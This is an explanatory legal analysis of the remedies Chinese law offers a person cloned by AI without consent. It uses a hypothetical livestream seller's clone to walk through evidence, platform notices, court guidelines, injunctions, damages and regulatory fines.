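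The rules could reasonably let the actor and the studio agree that the finished film may stay available while the studio deletes the scans and the model and makes no new scenes. The draft's exception for other agreements could allow this, but only if the final text also let the studio keep the actor's face in the film. Lin's presenter is different because it produces new sales talk every night, and the shop can replace it with an invented one.

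## What can be done when there was no consent

Suppose the shop assistant Lin turned down the kitchenware shop's offer and never licensed her face to anyone. A customer then sends her a link to a Douyin livestream in which she appears to be selling knives for an account she doesn't know. Someone has cloned her from recordings of her old streams.

Lin can complain to Douyin, ask a court for an urgent order, sue, report the seller to regulators and perhaps go to the police. Current law provides all of these options, and she can use several at once. The draft would add duties for companies and fines for neglecting them, but none of the published accounts mentions compensation for the person copied.

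### Saving the evidence

Lin should record the stream before she complains, because the seller may delete it or rename the account. She needs the link, the account's name and number, the date and time, the product page, the sales figures and any AI label. Screenshots are easy to fake, so Chinese claimants often have a notary record the page or use a timestamping service. Buying a knife can also help, since the parcel or invoice may name a company.

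She should also keep her old streams. Her claim about personal information depends on showing that the seller used her data, and if the clone repeats her gestures and phrases from one of the streams, that suggests which recording the seller used.

A hidden label in the video file may show which AI service made it. Since September 2025, China's labelling rules have required AI services to put this label, containing the provider's name or code, in each file. But editing or reposting a video can remove the label, and some people who copy a likeness without consent use software that never adds one.

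Others hold the rest of the evidence. Douyin has a record of who registered the account, and under an existing judicial interpretation a court can order a platform to hand over a user's name and contact details. The seller knows which recordings went into the clone. According to *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (程, 2026), a commentary on the Supreme People's Court guidelines, if a party refuses to produce documents or electronic data without a good reason, the court may accept the other side's claim that the evidence would have hurt the party that refused.

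That rule could help an actor who suspects a drama studio of blending her face, because she could ask for the studio's prompts and reference pictures. The guidelines go further for copyright. A claimant must first show that the AI produced the content and that it is substantially similar to the original work, according to 中国青年报's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). A developer that denies infringement must then give evidence about its training data and training process. To use this copyright rule, the actor would have to persuade a court to apply it to faces too.

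### Notifying the platform

Article 1195 of the Civil Code lets Lin notify Douyin that a user is infringing her rights. Her notice must include preliminary evidence and her real identity. Douyin must then promptly forward the notice to the user and take necessary measures, such as removing the stream, based on the evidence and the type of service.

If Douyin does nothing after Lin's notice, it becomes jointly liable with the seller, but only for the additional harm. Suppose the account sold 1,000 knives before the notice and another 400 while Douyin ignored it. Douyin would share liability for the harm from the 400 later sales.

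The seller can reply under Article 1196 with a declaration that it has done nothing wrong, along with preliminary evidence, which might be a forged licence. Douyin must pass the declaration to Lin and tell her that she can complain to the authorities or sue. If Douyin doesn't hear within a reasonable time that she has done either, it must lift the measures, even if the licence is forged.

Under Article 1197, a platform that knows or should know about an infringement and fails to act is jointly liable with the user for the harm, even if nobody has sent it a notice. This matters most to people such as Wen Zhengrong, whose team once reported 50 fake accounts in a day. After that many reports, a platform would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to expect another copy. Few people at Douyin would recognise Lin, so she probably has to send a notice.

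The Code doesn't set a deadline in hours or days. A model case in 央广网's *网络暴力、AI仿冒带货怎么判？* (2026) gives some idea of what is fast enough. On 5 December 2024, a rights holder told an AI search service that its results linked to pirated television dramas, and the service removed the links the same day. A Shanghai court found the service not liable. The case was about copyright and involved only a few links, so it doesn't show how long a platform may take to decide whether a face is Lin's.

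### The Supreme People's Court guidelines

Global Times reports in *China’s top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026) that the guidelines of 7 September 2026 are the top court's first rules on AI disputes. The lawyer Sarah Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts had sometimes reached different results on liability for harm caused by AI.

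The official text of the Supreme People's Court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026) has 24 articles. Its document number, 法发〔2026〕10号, shows that it is guidance for judges, since the numbers of formal judicial interpretations begin with 法释.

Article 4 covers digital copies of people:

- **Faces and names:** A person can claim infringement if someone uses AI to process their name, likeness or similar traits without consent, generates a recognisable digital figure, and uses or publishes it.
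- **Voices:** A person can claim infringement if someone uses their voice as training material without consent and generates a recognisable synthetic voice that imitates their timbre, intonation and pronunciation.
- **Reputation:** Someone who makes a recognisable digital figure or voice behave improperly or tell lies infringes the right to reputation if this lowers the public's opinion of the person copied or of anyone else.
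- **People who have died:** Close relatives can sue under Article 994 of the Civil Code if an unauthorised digital figure infringes the dead person's name, likeness or reputation.

The first two rules apply unless the law provides otherwise, so the Civil Code's exceptions for news and teaching still hold. Neither rule adds an exception for satire. The third rule would also help a rival shopkeeper whom Lin's clone accused of selling fake steel.

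Article 4 is narrower than the Civil Code in some respects. The Code forbids even making a likeness without consent, while the guidelines refer to figures that someone has generated and then used or published. The voice rule applies only if the person's own voice was used for training, so it doesn't clearly cover a clone of an impressionist. The rule on faces applies only if someone processed the person's likeness or other traits, which a studio that accidentally generates a stranger's double may not have done. The people imitated in these cases could still sue under the Code, but the guidelines would help them less.

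Article 6 generally permits training on public personal information within reasonable limits, but it requires consent where the effect on the person is major. In deciding what is reasonable, a court should consider how sensitive the information is and what use the person could have expected when publishing it. Lin did not expect viewers to use her streams to build a digital human that sells knives.

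### Users and AI services

Article 7 of the guidelines covers AI service providers. According to its heading, courts should be cautious about holding them liable. In one of the two situations it describes, an AI system generates content that infringes someone's personality rights without anyone intending it. The provider is liable for the resulting harm if the person notifies it and it doesn't promptly stop generating that content.

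In the other situation, a user maliciously induces the system to produce infringing content, for example by typing prompts designed to copy an actress. The user is liable, and the provider can also be liable if it ignores a notice and fails to stop the output or block the prompts. In both situations, the notice must include preliminary evidence of infringement and the person's real identity.

Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained the reasoning in 央视新闻's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026). Providers cannot predict everything users will type, and they generate too much content to check each item in advance. But they can and should act once someone tells them about a particular problem. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), an article in the court system's newspaper, 人民法院报, describes this as applying the notice rule in Article 1195 by analogy.

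Blocking future output is harder than removing a video. If Lin sends a notice to an AI video service, blocking her name would do little, because hardly anyone would type it. The seller would upload her picture, so the service would need to recognise her face in new uploads. To do that, it would have to keep a template of her face, which requires a lawful basis under the PIPL. A court would have to decide whether "necessary measures" include face recognition of this kind.

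Lin may also not know which service made the clone. If she finds out, the notice rule should not protect a company that built the clone to order. A vendor that accepts photographs of her and delivers a finished presenter has itself processed her likeness, so Article 4 fits better than Article 7.

### Asking for an urgent court order

A lawsuit can take months, and the clone could keep selling knives during that time. Article 997 of the Civil Code lets Lin ask a court, without suing first, to order someone to stop infringing her personality rights or to prevent an imminent infringement. She needs evidence of the infringement and must show that delay would cause harm that is difficult to repair.

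Article 8 of the guidelines applies this remedy to AI. Si Yanli, deputy head of the court's research office, gave the example of a victim whose face is used in an AI fake to spread sexual rumours. According to 中国青年报, the court can order users to stop, and order platforms and AI services to take measures to prevent further harm. This would help Lin, because an order against Douyin could work even if nobody knew who ran the account.

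One of the court's September model cases is an example of a successful application, although it did not involve AI. Two video bloggers with more than 20 million followers between them had been insulting another blogger online since July 2023 and encouraging fans to attack her. She sued in October, but the abuse continued, and in March 2024 she asked for an order to stop it. A court in Jilin province ordered them to stop for six months and warned that it could fine or detain them if they disobeyed.

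人民法院报's *守好网络法治防线 护航数字经济行稳致远* (2026) explains how judges should assess such requests:

1. They judge urgency by how the infringement works and how fast and far it is spreading.
2. They ask whether compensation after a trial could make up for the harm, considering which right is involved.
3. They choose measures that fit the infringement and go no further than necessary.

Lin has a strong argument that her case is urgent, but the seller could argue that money would repair the harm from a stream about knives. Her case would be stronger if the clone sold fake medicine to her regular customers, because some of them might never trust her again. A sexual fake is the clearest example of harm that money can't repair.

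The third factor limits what she can ask for. A court could order Douyin to remove streams that show her face, but probably not to suspend every digital human from the same supplier. The Tsinghua law professor Shen Weixing similarly said in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026) that an order must leave AI platforms enough room to develop.

程 argues that an order that takes effect today helps a victim far more than a judgment in six months. That advantage depends on the court acting quickly, and Article 997 sets no deadline for its decision. The blogger in the model case had already endured about eight months of abuse when she applied.

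### Suing for damages

Lin can ask a court to order the seller to stop, apologise and pay damages. An order to stop or apologise does not always require fault. In the voice actor Yin's case, for example, the AI company had to apologise but paid no damages. There is no time limit on asking for either order, but a claim for damages normally expires three years after the victim learns of the infringement and who is responsible.

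Under Article 1182 of the Civil Code, Lin can base her financial claim on either her own loss or the seller's gain. If neither is clear and the two sides cannot agree, the court sets the sum. A judicial interpretation on online personality rights caps that sum at 500,000 yuan and lets claimants recover reasonable costs, including lawyers' fees.

The choice makes a large difference in Lin's case. The shop once offered her 2,500 yuan a month for a licence, and at that rate three months of use would be worth 7,500 yuan. The seller could point to the Mirafans price of 500 yuan a month and offer 1,500 yuan. If it made 20 yuan on each of its 1,400 knives, its profit was 28,000 yuan, though some customers would have bought a knife from anyone. Even the highest figure may seem small compared with the work of a lawsuit. The court's newspaper listed the cost of suing, missing complaint channels and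 difficulties of proof among the problems Article 8 was meant to address (*人民法院报, 2026, 技术不是“免责牌”*).

Article 1183 adds compensation for serious mental distress. A stream about knives might not qualify, but a sexual fake very probably would.

Under Article 69 of the PIPL, a company that decides how to handle personal information must pay for harm it causes by infringing someone's rights, unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Lin would therefore not have to prove the seller's fault, but she would still have to show that the seller used her data and that she suffered harm. Article 3 of the guidelines makes fault the ordinary rule but keeps any statutory presumption of fault, so Shen's summary of them, that there is no liability without fault, is a little too simple.

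The presumption of fault may not apply to everyone involved. Suppose Lin's manager had forged her consent form and the vendor had built the presenter on the shop's instructions. The shop would have to disprove its fault. Because the vendor only handled the data on the shop's behalf, Lin would probably have to prove that it had been careless, for example by showing that it never contacted her.

### What courts have awarded

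In July 2025 the Beijing Internet Court awarded the educator in the parenting books case 120,000 yuan for financial loss and costs, and ordered an apology, according to 央广网. The educator had asked for 250,000 yuan, the amount Yin received in 2024. The Supreme People's Court published the educator's case as a model case in September 2026.

The defendant in the educator's case was a company that sold the books and had hired a livestream seller to promote them. The company had not made the videos, but its contract with the seller made it responsible if they infringed anyone's rights, and gave it control over the content. The videos made obvious and heavy use of a well-known person's face and voice, yet the company never asked where the material came from. The court held that the seller's deliberate infringement and the company's carelessness had together caused the harm.

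This helps depicted persons, because a brand is often easier to find than the person who made its advertisement. A brand also can't avoid liability to the depicted person by having a contractor make the video. The two are jointly liable, so the educator could collect the whole sum from the company.

A well-known actor has also won a case over a face-swapped short drama, according to 人民日报's *AI换脸拟声、AI复活逝者，最高法划红线了！* (2026). The actor sued both the producer and the company that showed the series. The court rejected "technical coincidence" as an excuse and ordered a written apology and compensation. The ruling suggests that drama studios can't defend themselves by claiming that the software produced a star's face by chance. The newspaper doesn't name the court or give the sum, so the case is of limited use for estimating damages.

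Claims against the companies that provide AI models may bring in less money. In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, the legal scholar 徐伟 (2026) argues that these companies should usually pay low damages because they are at most negligent when their system generates infringing content, and often only the user who typed the prompt sees the result. He would not normally award damages for mental distress or for harm caused when someone later spreads the content. He would also replace apologies with corrections sent to users who saw the content.

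His argument works well for a chatbot that tells one user a lie about Lin, but less well for a cloned presenter, which is made to be shown to an audience. If the AI company did not have to pay for harm from the broadcast, Lin would have to find the seller to be compensated. His distinction is fairer if the company did not know about the clone than if it ignored her notice.

徐伟 also writes that no Chinese court has yet ruled on personality rights in a case of this kind. The 人民法院报 article on the guidelines' drafting seems to contradict him. It mentions one case where a court found an AI provider not liable for a false answer, and another where a court held a provider liable after its system generated a false criminal accusation.

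Deceived customers have a separate claim. Under the guidelines, courts should support punitive damages when a seller commits fraud by using AI to imitate a celebrity. China's consumer law sets these damages at three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan. The skincare sets that Wu Yue's clone helped to sell cost about 79 yuan each, so each deceived buyer could claim the minimum as well as a refund. If the buyers in all 6,732 sales in the livestream figures were deceived and made claims, the seller would owe about 3.4 million yuan in punitive damages. None of that would go to Wu. Few people sue over a 79-yuan purchase, but the threat could still deter a company with assets to lose.

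### Going to regulators and the police

Lin can complain to a regulator for free. She can report misuse of her personal information to the CAC under Article 65 of the PIPL, and misleading advertising to the market regulator. Officials have investigative powers that she lacks, and can act against tools as well as accounts. By July 2026, one CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm 植德's *人工智能月刊 (2026)*. Any fine goes to the state, so Lin would still need to sue for compensation.

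She should go to the police if the clone is part of a fraud, for example if it asks her relatives for money. Fraud becomes a crime when the amount reaches 3,000 to 10,000 yuan, depending on the province. Using her face without consent to sell real knives may be illegal advertising but not criminal fraud, because the customers receive the knives. If the knives never arrive, the police have a much stronger case. The police can also punish lesser offences, as they did in the Datong case.

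### What the draft's enforcement would add

According to CTILS, the draft would require providers to monitor risks with both software and human reviewers, and to keep logs. If they found illegal activity, they would have to promptly take measures such as repeating identity checks, issuing warnings, restricting features or ending the service. If the risk was significant, they would have to suspend or end the service immediately, cancel the digital human and remedy its effects. They would also have to provide convenient channels for complaints and reports, and reply in good time.

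Much of this already exists in the deep synthesis rules, which require providers to verify users' identities, handle complaints and act against illegal content. The table compares what Lin can use now with what the draft would change.

| What Lin needs | Current law | What the draft would change |
|---|---|---|
| A rule against recognisable clones | The Civil Code, as the court guidelines explain it | The CAC could enforce its own rule |
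| Removal of the stream | The platform must act after a valid notice, or earlier if it should know | Providers would have to monitor for risks themselves |
| The seller's name | Platforms verify users, and a court can order disclosure | Providers would check suspicious users again |
| An end to the clone itself | A court can order the people and companies involved to act | Providers would have to cancel it if the risk was significant |
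| Somewhere to complain | Providers of synthetic media must have a complaint channel | Digital human services would have a specific duty |
| Compensation | The Civil Code and the PIPL | Nothing reported |

The guidelines and the two statutes therefore already provide most of what the draft would give someone who has found a clone and can afford to act, but they do not replace the draft's rules on preventing clones. A court can act only after somebody brings a case, while the CAC could inspect a vendor that had never received a complaint. The guidelines also refer to consent without setting out how a studio must obtain it, and they do not require a studio to cancel a lawful digital human when the depicted person withdraws consent.

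Cancelling the clone would probably help Lin more than another identity check. If Douyin removes only the stream, the seller can put the same clone on a new account the next day, whereas requiring the vendor that runs the clone to cancel it would force the seller to build another. But cancellation doesn't work if the seller runs the software on a private computer.

### Which fine would apply

Penalties under Article 24 of the draft start with warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the problem. The CAC could impose fines if a company refused to comply or the circumstances were serious. The PIPL's penalties are in Article 66.

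| Situation | Draft, Article 24 | PIPL, Article 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach | Warning, public criticism and an order to correct | Order to correct, warning and confiscation of illegal gains |
| Refusal to correct | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and suspension of services | Up to 1 million yuan |
| Serious circumstances | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and suspension of services | Up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover |
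| Danger to life or health, with harmful consequences | 100,000 to 200,000 yuan | No separate level |

The draft's fines are low because the State Council limits the fines a regulator can set in its own measures. In 2021 it capped new fines in such measures at 100,000 yuan in most cases, and at 200,000 yuan where a breach endangers life, health or financial security and has harmful consequences. The CAC would need the State Council's approval to exceed those limits.

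For companies with annual turnover above 1 billion yuan, the PIPL's 5 per cent limit exceeds 50 million yuan. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi more than 8 billion yuan for breaches of the PIPL and two other data laws, so regulators do not treat 50 million as an overall limit. Only authorities at provincial level or above can impose the highest PIPL fines, and only in serious circumstances. Regulators can also fine the managers responsible under the PIPL, by up to 1 million yuan each in serious cases.

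When a single act breaks both the PIPL and the draft rules, the Administrative Penalty Law allows only one fine, under whichever sets the higher amount. A studio that scanned thousands of actors without separate consent would face the PIPL's penalty rather than the draft's. The CAC also couldn't use Article 24 of the draft to get around the PIPL's conditions, because a regulator's rules must stay within the penalties a statute has already set for the same conduct.

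Article 24 would matter more for breaches that the PIPL doesn't cover. If the studio had proper consent but left the "digital human" label off its presenter, the PIPL would not apply to the missing label. If it lacked both consent and a label, it would have committed two separate acts and might receive two fines.

A fine of 100,000 yuan would hurt the kitchenware shop but not Douyin, which would probably worry more about a suspension of its services. The fine might not deter the most determined sellers either, because they could earn more than that from one successful clone and disappear before the CAC could order any correction.

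### Whether the duties are too broad

Xiangxiang Ma, a partner at the law firm AnJie Broad who wrote the CTILS commentary, supports the draft's aims but calls its approach to platforms "one-size-fits-all". Large platforms already have the software and staff to review content, because earlier rules required them. Small platforms would have to build the same system on a much smaller budget. Ma points to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which places heavier duties on platforms with more users and greater effects on society.

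Ma's own account of the draft partly answers this objection. Ma describes the technology and staff that providers need as proportionate to the scale of their operations, so a company with five employees would not need a review team like Douyin's. But it would apparently still have duties such as risk monitoring and emergency planning. The simplified data rules for small handlers show that the CAC is willing to write lighter procedures. It could do the same here without weakening the consent requirement, which is little more burdensome for a small studio than for a large one.

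Ma also wants companies that supply basic infrastructure to have different duties from companies that control the content. This makes sense for a firm that rents out computing power and never sees the likenesses being used, but less sense for a supplier of voice-cloning software, which can ask for proof of consent before it accepts a recording.

The other main criticism concerns the Civil Code's notice system. Under the Code, a platform considers the evidence, forwards the notice and gives the user a chance to answer, and it does not have to accept every complaint as true. The draft would require immediate suspension or cancellation where the risk was significant, and Ma thinks it is unclear how the two procedures fit together. A platform that fears a fine may remove content before checking whether the complaint is valid.

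Suppose an actress has licensed a digital double to a cosmetics brand, and a competitor reports it as a fake on the morning of a major sale. Under the Code, the brand can send Douyin the licence and ask it to restore the stream. But if Douyin has already had the vendor cancel the double, the brand would miss the sale, even though the competitor would be liable for a false notice.

The final rules could avoid this by separating suspension from cancellation. A provider could immediately suspend a suspicious digital human and contact the person depicted, then cancel it only if that person said they had not consented or the company failed to produce a valid authorisation. Ma does not propose this, but asks more generally for explicit guidance, a gradual introduction of the rules and regular reviews of whether they work.

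The case for broad duties is that a victim often can't find the person who copied her. Chen Bing thinks the draft's best feature is that it covers the whole chain, from technology suppliers to platforms, because this prevents companies from blaming one another. Lin doesn't know who runs the knife account, but the vendor has a record of its customer and Douyin has a record of the registered user. If both companies had to check for consent, a thief would need to deceive both of them.

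The educator's case shows that courts already accept part of this reasoning. The bookseller was liable because it had the power to check the videos but did not. That is a good test for the draft too, and fairer than a company's size alone, since a tiny studio can do a lot of harm with one convincing clone.

Chen proposes licences and full audits for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and financial trading, and lighter supervision, mostly during or after use, for entertainment and basic customer service. His position is therefore closer to Ma's than it first appears. But a digital shop assistant would get the lighter supervision even if its face had been copied without consent, so Chen's risk levels would need to account for the risk to the person copied as well as the risk to customers.
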